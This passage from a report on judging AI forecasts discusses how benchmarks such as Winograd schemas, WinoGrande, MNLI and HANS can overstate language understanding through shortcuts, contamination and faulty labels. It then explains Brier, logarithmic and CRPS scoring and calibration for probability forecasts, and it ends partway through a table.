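The record was between 60% and 70% when the question opened, but forecasters could revise their answers until May 2020, months after researchers had reported 90.1%, so that median may not show much foresight. Scores in the real contest could also have been lower, since entrants had to bring a laptop, run their program on unseen problems and accept limits on internet access. The question could have been resolved without the contest if it had named published scores as a fallback.

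### Easy sentences and paired scoring

A system might score 90% without the background knowledge that the designers had in mind. In *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018), Trichelair, Emami and colleagues had people look for sentences that broke the Google-proof rule, and found 37 among the 273. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People talk about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees. The largest version of GPT-2 in the study got 91.9% of the 37 right, but 65.7% of the others.

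Trichelair and colleagues also swapped the two nouns in 131 sentences where doing so reversed the correct answer. For example, if Emma doesn't pass the ball to Janie although "she" was open, "she" refers to Janie. When the names are swapped, "she" refers to Emma. After the swaps, GPT-2's accuracy fell from 67.9% to 61.8%, and that of a group of 14 language models fell from 63.4% to 53.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

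The 37 easy sentences don't explain the later scores. Leaving them out lowers GPT-2's overall result by 3.5 points, but in *Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), it lowered the accuracy of a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on WinoGrande only from 89.7% to 89.5%. That model was much like the one that had scored 90.1%.

Elazar and colleagues proposed three other explanations for the apparent progress: lax scoring, artefacts (accidental patterns in the sentences that act as shortcuts) and knowledge leaking from large training sets.

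A stricter scoring method gives a point only when a model gets both sentences of a pair right, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Under this method, RoBERTa's score dropped from 89.7% to 79.4% on the original Winograd schemas and from 71.5% to 58.5% on WinoGrande.

Scores inevitably drop under this rule, so the size of the drop matters more than the fact that it occurs. The two scores on the original schemas correspond to 28 wrong answers in 28 different pairs out of 136. In each of those pairs, the model must have chosen the same noun both times, despite the changed word. In the other 108, it switched correctly. People would lose points too. If they get 92% of single sentences right and their mistakes are unrelated, they would get both right in about 85% of pairs. The model would then trail people by about 5 points instead of 2, which delays the date of human-level performance but doesn't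 mean the model is guessing.

To look for artefacts, the researchers tested RoBERTa on sentences with both nouns removed, and on only the part with the pronoun, such as "because it is too large". People couldn't solve these reliably. RoBERTa, which still had the two nouns as answer options, scored 60.7% and 64.9% on the two versions. So some sentences must contain clues that the designers missed, but a model that relied only on these clues would still score far below 90%.

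The evidence on leakage is harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning by asking them to complete sentences such as "the trophy is too ___" with "large" or "small". Under paired scoring, all the models performed about as well as guessing. The researchers concluded that most of the progress had come from fine-tuning on thousands of similar sentences, not from common sense learned from general text.

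GPT-3 scored 88.3% without fine-tuning, which is an obvious objection to Elazar and colleagues' argument. They respond that its training text included some of the test questions. This kind of contamination is common. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that RedPajama, a public collection of training text, contains 58.2% of the test's sentences. These findings don't show how many points contamination added to GPT-3's score. DeBERTa's score on SuperGLUE's hidden schemas is better protected against contamination, but DeBERTa was fine-tuned, so its score is still open to the objection about training.

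### WinoGrande and its filter

In *WinoGrande* (2019), Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues wanted to know whether models had acquired common sense or were exploiting quirks of the data. They paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences, then used an algorithm to remove those with patterns that gave away the answer.

The algorithm first used RoBERTa to convert each sentence into a list of numbers. It then trained many simple classifiers on random parts of the data and discarded sentences that more than 75% of the classifiers got right, repeating this until 12,282 sentences remained. The reasoning was that a sentence probably contains a shortcut if such a simple program can find the answer.

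People scored 94% on WinoGrande, and the best model scored 79.1%. The gap was partly due to how the dataset was filtered. The filter removed sentences that were easy for classifiers using RoBERTa's representations, and RoBERTa was then the best model. The gap narrowed quickly, and a fine-tuned version of T5 reached about 91% in 2021.

Kocijan and colleagues object to many of the sentences. In one, a waiter couldn't cover round tables with square tablecloths, and the question is which of the two were square. Another, about choosing a knife over a gun for a duel, is hard for anyone to understand. The filter also often deleted one sentence of a pair, and by the survey's count, 56% of the remaining sentences have no partner. This is a serious loss, because the partner guarantees that a rule ignoring the changed word will score 50%.

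Faulty test sentences also make it hard to say when a model has reached human level. Gevers and colleagues list GPT-4 at 87.5% with few-shot testing, below the human score of 94%. They also found that 82 of the 1,267 sentences in the validation set (6.5%) were ungrammatical or broke the rules for schemas. Such sentences could account for most of a gap of a few points between a model and people.

### Rewording the sentences

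Gevers and colleagues rewrote the validation sentences so that the missing noun came at the end, and removed the faulty ones. Every model did worse on the new versions, although a model that understood the originals should also understand these.

| Model | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| Llama 2 70B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 66% | 56% |
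| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% |

The team also labelled each sentence by the kind of knowledge it required. Llama 2 70B lost 11 points on sentences about social life and 4 on those about physical objects. Memorisation had little effect on the results, which fits an earlier finding that only about 1% of the validation set had appeared online.

The scoring method changed along with the wording, so these results don't establish that the models had been recognising familiar phrasings. On the original sentences, the researchers filled in each noun and compared the probabilities the model gave to the words that followed. On the reworded ones, no words follow, so they compared the probabilities of the nouns themselves. A common noun can then score higher than a rare one just because it is common. The method may also understate what models can do, since Gemma 2 27B scored 66% on the originals here, whereas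 its developers reported 83.7%. The newest models in the study date from 2024, so the results don't show how the much stronger models of 2026 would handle the same sentences.

### Were the early warnings right?

Several researchers had predicted that success on the test would mean little. In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" without solving the problem of understanding. Two months later, Ed Hovy remarked that a smart graduate student could probably solve it with the right resources. Craig Boutilier pointed out in 2012 that challenges tend to get solved sooner or later, and asked the designers whether success would convince them that a program was intelligent. In 2015, Dan Weld argued that researchers would find ways to game any narrow test.

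Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2012 paper, judge that the critics "all turned out to be correct". Their judgment carries some weight because the designers were admitting that their own test had failed. They also had specific evidence, such as models that chose the right noun but couldn't pick the right explanation for the choice.

The verdict is too generous in places. To show that Hovy's prediction came true, the survey cites its own first author, who was a graduate student when his system scored 72.5%. The survey calls this score close to human performance, but it is about 20 points lower. The survey also counts Ortiz among the critics because he suggested in 2013 that systems should have to explain their answers. But in 2016 he told IEEE Spectrum that a convincing win would demonstrate "a significant amount of commonsense knowledge".

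Hofstadter's forecast was the most detailed, and it only partly came true. He expected engineers to look for clever tricks that worked on this one kind of problem, and fine-tuning RoBERTa on about 40,000 similar sentences fits that description well. But GPT-3, which OpenAI built to predict text of every kind, scored within two points of the fine-tuned RoBERTa. Even if contamination inflated GPT-3's score, its approach was broader than the one Hofstadter described.

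## Whether passing a benchmark shows understanding

Models scored above 90% on Winograd schemas in 2019, yet two of the test's designers later agreed that it had failed to measure common sense. The same can happen with any benchmark. A forecaster predicting an ability has to name something measurable, so they pick a test that only a system with that ability seems likely to pass. Developers then spend years raising scores on the test and may find a way to do so without producing the ability, which fulfils the forecast as worded but not as intended.

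A checker can investigate whether a model relies on a suspected shortcut by changing the test items so that the shortcut and the intended ability lead to different answers. Researchers tried three versions of this method in 2018 and 2019. The models they tested are long obsolete, but the methods still work on newer ones.

### Hiding half of the question

GLUE's MNLI task tests natural language inference, which means working out whether one sentence (the premise) implies or contradicts another (the hypothesis). For each premise in the dataset, crowdworkers wrote one hypothesis that it implied, one that it contradicted and one that might or might not be true.

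Nobody can do natural language inference properly without reading the premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It looked only at which words and pairs of neighbouring words each hypothesis contained. It got about 53% of MNLI's test items right, compared with 35% for always giving the most common answer. On SNLI, an older dataset built from photo captions, it scored 67%, compared with 34% for the same baseline.

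The clues came from the crowdworkers' habits. An easy way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so words like "nobody" and "never" usually meant a contradiction. Workers who needed a statement that might or might not be true often added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick" for two dogs running through a field. That example appeared in SNLI's instructions, which probably encouraged people to copy the pattern. "Cat" was a strong sign of contradiction in SNLI, most likely because so many photos showed dogs.

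This shows that a model could reach 53% without comparing the two sentences, but not that better models worked this way. Gururangan and colleagues therefore split the test into "easy" items, which the classifier had got right, and "hard" items, which it had got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 77.0% on MNLI overall, 87.6% on the easy items and 64.1% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that people had overestimated progress on the task. That seems right, but 64.1% is still far above guessing, and the clues in the hard items tended to point to the wrong answer, so the model must have been getting something from the premise.

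### Items that break the shortcut

Hiding the premise can't expose a shortcut that uses both sentences. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models treated a premise as implying any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this shortcut gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but the wrong one when it is "The actor was paid by the judge". MNLI's training data contained 2,158 examples that supported the shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it, so training did little to discourage it.

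The researchers wrote 30 sentence templates and generated 1,000 items from each to make a test called HANS. Ten templates targeted the assumption about shared words, and the other twenty targeted two narrower versions of it. One of these is that a premise implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would imply that the actor danced. The assumptions gave the right answer on half of the templates and the wrong answer on the other half.

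McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, which scored 84% on it. On HANS, all four nearly always answered that the premise implied the hypothesis. They scored almost perfectly where the shortcut worked and mostly below 10% where it failed, when guessing would have scored 50%. BERT got every item wrong when the hypothesis swapped the two people's roles, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". A score this far below chance is more informative than one near 50% because it shows which rule the model was following.

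People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Crowdworkers averaged 76% on HANS, whereas Nangia and Bowman's crowdworkers had scored 92% on MNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. But the HANS crowdworkers did about equally well on both halves of the dataset, so they probably weren't using the shortcut.

The models' failure came largely from their training data. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI's 392,702, BERT did very well on HANS. But some of the improvement may have come from new shortcuts. When the researchers left out passive sentences that implied the hypothesis but kept passive sentences that didn't, BERT got 0% on the kind they had left out, perhaps because it had learned that a passive premise never implies the hypothesis. A high score on a diagnostic test is therefore weaker evidence of understanding if the model trained on items of the same kind.

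### Mirrored arguments

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a task in which a system reads a claim and a reason, then picks the unstated assumption that connects them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

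In the best of 20 training runs, BERT scored 77%, about three points below the 79.8% average for people without training in the task. The median run scored 71.2%, nearly nine points below that average. People with training averaged 90.9%.

The researchers then removed the claims and reasons, which left BERT with only the two assumptions and no argument to understand. It still reached 71%. One clue was the word "not". When only one assumption contained it, that assumption was correct 61% of the time across the whole dataset but only 52% of the time in the test items, so BERT must have used other clues too.

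Niven and Kao cancelled out such clues by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. If the claim is now that Google is a harmful monopoly, the correct assumption is that all other search engines redirect to it. As with paired Winograd sentences, a model that uses only the assumptions will get one item in each pair right and the other wrong. On the combined set, BERT's best run scored 53% and its average was 50%.

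Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". Their results support this for a model trained on only 1,210 examples. BERT's best run would have fulfilled the wording of a hypothetical 2018 forecast that a machine would come within five points of ordinary people on this task by the end of 2019, but BERT's results on the mirrored items show that the forecast's intent would not have been met.

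Metaculus' *When will AI out-perform humans on argument reasoning tasks?* (2020) opened ten months after these results. The title doesn't specify which task or which people, so the difficulty depends heavily on the resolution criterion. Given Niven and Kao's numbers, a model could beat untrained people on the original items with a score of 80%, three points above BERT's best run, and it could use clues to do so. Beating trained people on the mirrored items would probably take more than 90%, and clues in the assumptions wouldn't help.

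The median forecast on Metaculus moved from 3 May 2026 in December 2024 to 16 September 2026 by November 2025. By then, the 68 forecasters collectively gave a 25% chance to dates before 9 September 2025, which had already passed. Some may have thought a model had already succeeded without anyone recording it, and others had probably not updated their forecasts.

The median date has since passed too. The question closes to forecasts on 1 January 2027 and is scheduled to resolve three years later. There are few published scores for recent models on the mirrored items, so if the criterion relies on them, someone may have to run the test to resolve the question.

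### How newer models do

Newer models do much better on HANS. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) compared GPT-4o, given no examples, with BERT fine-tuned on MNLI.

| | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 91% | 82% |
| Crowdworkers | 92% | 76% |
| Linguists | — | 97% |

GPT-4o beat the crowdworkers on HANS but was 15 points behind the linguists. Even on HANS, a model can score higher without understanding more. When Min and colleagues added a formal representation of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87%, but its MNLI score fell to 75%. The scores changed because the additions exaggerated small differences between the sentences and made the model more likely to answer that one didn't imply the other.

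In November 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, returned to the method of hiding part of the input. They tested eight large language models and several older fine-tuned ones on items with whole classes of words removed. They measured the share of above-chance performance that survived:

R = 100 × (score on altered items − chance) ÷ (score on original items − chance).

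RoBERTa scored 87.8% on MNLI. With nouns removed, it scored about 73%, keeping 72% of its lead over guessing, although people find many items like these difficult or impossible to label. The systems that answered without reasoning first kept 36% to 72% of their lead on MNLI, but 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, the one model that reasoned before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, but the researchers tested it on only 400 items from each task.

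ANLI was also harder with the sentences intact, and the large language models scored between 51% and 78% on it. An earlier study, *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), found that even the largest Llama 3.1 model stayed below 70% on ANLI's hardest round. Neither study shows the best that AI could do in late 2026. *Lost in Inference* dates from 2024, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis didn't include the strongest models of the time and ran seven of their eight without reasoning.

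The choice of prompt and scoring method may also affect the score. GPT-4o scored 91% on MNLI in one of these studies and 81.5% in another. That gap is large enough to change whether many forecasts of human-level performance count as fulfilled.

### Contamination

A model that can answer an MNLI item after the nouns are removed might be using clues in the remaining words, or it might have seen the item in training. Such contamination is a serious worry for benchmarks that have been online for years.

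The most direct check for contamination is to search the training text for long strings of words from the test. Madaan and colleagues did this for two models they trained themselves, then compared scores on all items with scores on items that had little or no overlap. Contamination made virtually no difference to scores on the inference datasets they studied.

Finding some of a test's text in training data doesn't always mean that a model was trained on the test itself. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched a public collection of training text and found 72% of the premises in ANLI's first round but only 21% of those in MNLI. The first-round ANLI premises came from Wikipedia, which is in most training data. Long hypotheses, which people wrote for the tests, turned up only 1% to 4% of the time. Exact searches miss paraphrased copies, so finding no match doesn't prove that a model wasn't trained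 on an item.

If memory explained the scores, they should drop less when words are missing from items whose premises appear in the training text. In 80 comparisons, the researchers found seven statistically reliable differences, some in each direction, while chance alone would produce about four.

Their best evidence comes from 368 items that none of the models could have seen, built from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote most of the hypotheses, some according to MNLI's original instructions and others under rules that banned known clues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the items without knowing the intended answers, and the researchers discarded any item on which a volunteer disagreed. The table gives the share of above-chance performance that five of the models kept.

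| Model | No nouns, MNLI style | No nouns, clues banned | Only nouns and verbs, MNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, clues banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 47% | 49% | 71% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 75% | 57% | 50% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 51% | 56% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 49% | 46% | 70% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 52% | 37% | 42% | 68% |

When the nouns were removed but words such as "not" and "never" remained, every model kept more of its performance on the items written in MNLI's style than on the other items. This advantage reversed when only nouns and verbs were kept, which removed those words. Memorization can't explain this pattern, because the items were new.

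With the sentences intact, all eight models correctly answered 93% to 98% of the items that lacked the known clues. They could evidently do the task without those clues, though they benefited from them elsewhere. But these items were easier than MNLI's, and most had been checked by only one volunteer. They may also contain unidentified clues, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that inference items written by language models have giveaway patterns too.

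A model can also do well on a reading test because it already knows the answers. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested six models on yes-or-no questions about biomedical passages, then again without the passages. The models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, and the researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the questions. Most likely, the models knew enough biomedicine to answer without the passages. That ability is useful, but it isn't what someone forecasting reading comprehension would have in mind.

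### Wrong labels and construct validity

Wrong labels can make a model look worse or better than it is. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 MNLI items on which the largest Llama 3.1 model was marked wrong, and found some ambiguity in all of them. On one item, 31 of 100 people had given the same answer as the model. On another, the model agreed with most of the 100 people, but the official label was different. The model's remaining errors on MNLI are therefore weak evidence that it misunderstood the sentences.

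Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, found that faulty labels had obscured real failures. They revised items from fifteen popular benchmarks to minimise wrong labels and ambiguity, and the leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school maths word problems. A checker has to read the items that a model got wrong, because when a model scores 95% on a test with many bad labels, it is easy to assume that the missing 5% is noise.

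A test can measure the wrong thing even if all its labels are correct. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that when construct validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. It also offers a checklist for benchmark designers.

One way to examine a test's validity is to compare it with other tests. Psychologists look for similar results from tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and for results that can differ between tests of different abilities (discriminant validity). *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks.

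MNLI and HANS both test whether a system can tell what follows from a sentence, so a system with that ability should do well on both. BERT scored 84% on MNLI but 52% on HANS, as if the two tested different abilities. GPT-4o's scores of 91% and 82% are much closer together, so its MNLI score is better evidence of the ability than BERT's was. Anyone checking a forecast that names a benchmark can make the same comparison if a second test of the same ability exists.

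### The dispute over understanding

Gururangan and colleagues, McCoy and colleagues, and Niven and Kao all argued that benchmark scores overstated what models could do, and they made a strong case about the models of 2018 and 2019. The best reply is that a flawed test doesn't prove a model lacks the ability. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis write that understanding an MNLI item is enough to answer it but isn't necessary, so a score doesn't show whether the model understood. Results on the new items without known clues suggest that recent models can answer the harder way, by understanding the item.

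In 2021, Bowman made the opposite complaint, that researchers reacting to hype often played down the field's successes, partly by citing the failures of outdated models as if they still applied. For example, it is misleading to quote BERT's HANS score as a limit of AI, because GPT-4o scored 30 points higher. Critics can answer that a higher score doesn't mean the weakness has gone, and all eight models in the 2026 study still benefited from MNLI's clues. A checker can avoid using outdated results by judging each forecast against models from the year it covers. BERT's HANS score is much better evidence about a forecast for 2019 than about one for 2026.

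The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more fundamental objection in 2020. They defined meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends, and argued that a system trained only on text has no way to learn it. In their thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate one of the people sending messages. It does well at small talk, but when the other person faces a bear and asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never encountered the things the words refer to.

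If Bender and Koller are right, good answers on a written test can't establish that a system trained only on text understands anything. One reply is that text may contain enough information about the world for a system to learn a good deal of what words mean. For instance, *For GPT-4 as with Humans* (2025) reports that GPT-4's judgements about whether complicated sentences sound acceptable depend, as people's do, on which information the sentence emphasises. The paper calls this "emergent understanding". Bender and Koller could accept all its results and still say that GPT-4 had only learned patterns in text. Another reply is that many recent models also train on images, so the argument doesn't apply to them in its original form.

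A checker can resolve most forecasts without deciding whether passing a benchmark shows understanding. Turing, for example, predicted how a machine would perform in conversation, and Bender and Koller's argument has no bearing on whether he was right. If someone predicted that a machine would "truly understand" language and meant something beyond any behaviour, no benchmark result could fulfil the forecast, and it cannot be decided.

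### Marcus's prediction about novels

Enthusiasts often accuse critics of demanding something harder each time a machine passes a test. A written prediction with a date makes it possible to check that accusation. In 2022, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that in 2029 AI would still be unable to "read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character, conflicts, motivations, etc." He added that the key would be "going beyond the literal text".

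The prediction is specific about the ability but vague about the level of performance required. "Reliably" could mean nine right answers out of ten or ninety-nine out of a hundred, and Marcus didn't say whether the questions should be answerable by an ordinary reader or a literature student. He also didn't specify which novel, and a model could answer questions about a famous one from the essays and study guides in its training data without reading the book.

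*By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, a market on the prediction site Manifold, addresses some of these gaps. Its creator, who will judge the result instead of Marcus, plans to use a novel published after the model's training, put the whole text in the prompt and ask questions about it. This rules out contamination and makes it much harder to answer from prior knowledge. The market still has no stated pass mark or human comparison.

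Forecasters overwhelmingly expect Marcus to be wrong. The Manifold market stood at 96% in April 2025. In October 2024, 397 forecasters on Barnett's Metaculus question, *Will AI be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions*, gave a 99% chance that AI would do so before 2030. By November 2025 the figure was 99.8%.

The evidence in the Manifold discussion is much weaker than those percentages suggest. One user gave ChatGPT a joke in which patients behind a fence chant "10", poke a passer-by in the eye when he looks through a hole, and start chanting "11". ChatGPT called the numbers arbitrary. A later reply quoted DeepSeek's R1 model, which explained that the patients were counting their victims. This is an improvement, but the joke is only a few sentences long, and it may have been in R1's training data. Another user reported that GPT-4 had discussed a whole short story, including what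 a character's payment signified.

A proper test would need several new novels, questions whose answers aren't stated in the text, and a group of people who had read the same books. Models have improved so much since 2022 that a current one would very probably pass the test the Manifold creator describes. Marcus's prediction can't come true until 2029, but if a model clearly passed before then, the prediction would almost certainly fail, because later models are unlikely to lose the ability.

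The discussion also shows that a charge of moving the goalposts should be judged against the original forecast. When the user described GPT-4's conversation about the short story, another user objected that the questions had been superficial. That objection is legitimate, because Marcus had specified from the start that answers should go beyond the literal text. Someone else doubted that AI would pass the exams of a rigorous literature degree by 2029. Marcus never made that forecast, so a model that failed those exams could still prove him wrong.

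The same distinction applies to HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built after BERT had done well on MNLI. HANS provides new evidence about the original claim rather than changing the standard, because both benchmarks test whether a system can tell if one sentence implies another. Linguists score 97% on HANS. If the researchers had also required BERT to explain its answers, they would have been testing a different ability.

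### When a verdict on intent is fair

A checker can fairly judge a forecast by its intent only if someone stated the intended ability before the result. The best evidence is the forecaster's own description, such as Marcus's list of plot, character, conflicts and motivations. If the forecaster named only a benchmark, the checker can use what the benchmark's designers wrote about its purpose before the result, as long as the forecaster seems to have shared that purpose.

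Researchers may invent the check later, as McCoy and colleagues did, because they often discover shortcuts only after models have started using them. The new items still have to test the ability the forecaster described, and suitable people should be able to pass them. If nobody stated the ability in advance, the checker should judge the forecast only as worded and leave its intent undecided.

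## Scoring forecasts given as probabilities

A checker can score a probability forecast by how much probability it put on what happened, and then average such scores over many questions. This avoids having to mark each forecast as simply right or wrong, which only suits plain "yes" or "no" forecasts. For example, the Metaculus crowd gave an 85% chance that a model would average 90 points on SuperGLUE by May 2020. No model did, so the forecast had put 15% on the actual outcome.

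### Three scoring rules

The Brier score for *N* questions is

(1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *x*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The SuperGLUE forecast scores (0.85 − 0)² = 0.7225. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% would have scored 0.25, so the crowd did almost three times as badly as a coin-tosser. If a model had reached 90, the crowd would have scored 0.0225 and the coin-tosser 0.25 again.

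This doesn't show that 50% was the better forecast at the time. If the true chance was *p*, the 85% forecast would score 0.7225 − 0.7*p* on average. That is lower, and so better, than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast whenever *p* is above 67.5%. If the true chance was 70%, for example, the crowd was 15 points too confident but would still score better on average than 50%.

The logarithmic score is −ln(*p*), where *p* is now the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are again better. The crowd gave "no" a 15% chance, so it scores 1.90, compared with 0.69 for the coin-tosser. The two rules differ most for forecasters who were nearly certain and wrong.

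| Probability given to an event that didn't happen | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 85% | 0.72 | 1.90 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, compares a forecaster who receives the infinite penalty for a wrong forecast of 100% to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and is out of the game. This penalty is reasonable for people who chose to write 100%, but bad for old forecasts in prose, because anyone who wrote "will" and was wrong once could never recover. The Brier score is more practical for prose forecasts.

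Many forecasts cover a range of dates or scores. The usual rule for them is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define as

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1{*y* ≤ *x*})² d*x*.

Here *F*(*x*) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a result of *x* or lower, and *y* is the actual result. The term 1{*y* ≤ *x*} is 0 when *x* is below the result and 1 otherwise. The formula is easier to follow as a long list of yes-or-no questions, each with its own Brier score. Metaculus asked when a model would match the human baseline on SuperGLUE, and the crowd's quartiles implied answers to three such questions. This happened on 30 December 2020.

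| Implied question | Crowd's probability | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 26 December 2020? | 25% | No | 0.0625 |
| By 11 March 2021? | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| By 28 June 2021? | 75% | Yes | 0.0625 |

The CRPS adds up these scores over every possible date instead of three. If a forecaster names one date with complete certainty, the CRPS equals the size of the error, so "11 March 2021" would score 71 days. We can therefore compare a single date with a full spread of probabilities. Metaculus rescales each question's range to between 0 and 1 so that it can average errors in days with errors in benchmark points.

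### Why honesty pays

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, gives a short proof for squared error. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes the probability is 85% expects to score 0.1275 by reporting 85%, 0.15 by reporting 100% and 0.25 by reporting 50%.

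Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Scoring by the unsquared distance between the probability and the outcome, for example, would reward exaggeration. The same person would expect a score of 0.255 for honestly reporting 85% and a better score, 0.15, for dishonestly reporting 100%.

A proper rule also stops rewarding honest probabilities if only the winner gets a prize. MacKay describes a World Cup prediction contest in the mathematics department at York, where players just behind the leader had a reason to gamble on extreme probabilities near the end. MacKay, who was leading with a few matches left, switched to cautious probabilities that turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers'. The runner-up had been submitting the bookmakers' probabilities all along, so the lead was safe. By then, neither MacKay nor the gamblers were stating their beliefs. Trading profits are also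 a poor substitute for a score. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a benchmark for AI forecasters, points out that traders can raise their profits by betting heavily on near-certain events, however well they predict.

Two proper scoring rules can still disagree about which forecaster did better. In MacKay's example, Brazil beats Ghana. One forecaster gave a Brazilian win 55% and a draw 45%, and another gave a win 50%, a draw 30% and a loss 20%. The logarithmic score favours the first forecaster, who gave the actual result a higher probability. The Brier score favours the second, who spread the remaining probability more evenly over the other outcomes. A checker should therefore choose the rule before looking at the results. This disagreement can't arise on a single question with only two possible outcomes.

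Crowds revise their forecasts as news comes in, so the checker also has to choose which day's forecast to score. Metaculus instead averages the scores over the time a question was open. Its "baseline" score uses a logarithmic scale on which a 50% guess earns 0 and certainty in the right answer earns 100. The crowd scored −125.7 on the 90-point SuperGLUE question. A steady 85% on the wrong answer would have earned about −174, so the crowd was probably less confident than that for part of the time.

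### Calibration

A checker can test calibration on yes-or-no questions by grouping similar forecasts and counting how often the events happened. Suppose that someone made ten forecasts of 80%, of which seven came true, and ten of 20%, of which one came true. The forecaster was 10 points too high in both groups, and the Brier score is 0.16. MacKay shows how to split such a score into three parts:

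Brier score = *f*(1 − *f*) − (1/*N*) Σ *N*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *f*)² + (1/*N*) Σ *N*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *f*ₖ)².

Here *f* is the overall share of events that happened, *N*ₖ is the number of forecasts in group *k*, *f*ₖ is the share that happened in that group, and *q*ₖ is the probability stated for it. In the example, the parts are 0.24 for how uncertain the events were, minus a credit of 0.09 for separating likely events from unlikely ones, plus a penalty of 0.01 for poor calibration.

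Eight of the twenty events happened, so a forecaster who had said 40% to every question would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.24. Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence of skill. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposes that forecasters make their predictions as sharp, or narrow, as they can while staying calibrated.

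When a forecast gives probabilities for a range of dates or scores, the checker finds the percentile at which the result fell. SuperGLUE's human-baseline question resolved at about the 26th percentile of the dates the crowd forecast, and the June 2021 record fell at about the 41st percentile of the scores it forecast, assuming the crowd spread its probability evenly between the published quartiles. If forecasts are calibrated, then over many questions about a tenth of the results should fall in each tenth of the percentile range.

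*Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) explains what the common departures mean. When results pile up at both ends, the forecasts were probably too narrow. A hump in the middle suggests that they were too wide, and a slope towards one end suggests bias in one direction.

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, examined the Metaculus questions on AI in 2021. Dillon took each crowd forecast a quarter of the way through the question's life, before the answers became obvious. Sixteen resolved questions had numerical answers and a clear bearing on the speed or safety of AI development. Eight came out on the faster or less safe side of the forecast and eight on the slower or safer side, so the crowd showed no bias in either direction. But the crowd was far too confident. Only two results fell in the middle half of its range, compared with the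 eight or so expected from a calibrated crowd. If the questions were independent, a calibrated crowd would do that badly about once in 500 tries. Those two questions were about how many papers would appear on some topic in a given year, which people can usually guess by extending the past trend.

### Reading a probability off survey dates

Expert surveys seldom ask about the exact year that a checker needs. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning researchers when various tasks would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. For writing a high-school history essay that would earn high marks and pass plagiarism checks, the median answers were 2, 7 and 15 years. Suppose the checker wants the probability at 5.5 years, around the end of 2021.

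Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, rounded down to the last probability whose date had passed, which is 10% here. The alternative is to interpolate, or draw a straight line between the two nearest points:

10% + 40% × (5.5 − 2) ÷ (7 − 2) = 38%.

| Method | Probability at 5.5 years | Brier score if feasible | Brier score if not |
|---|---|---|---|
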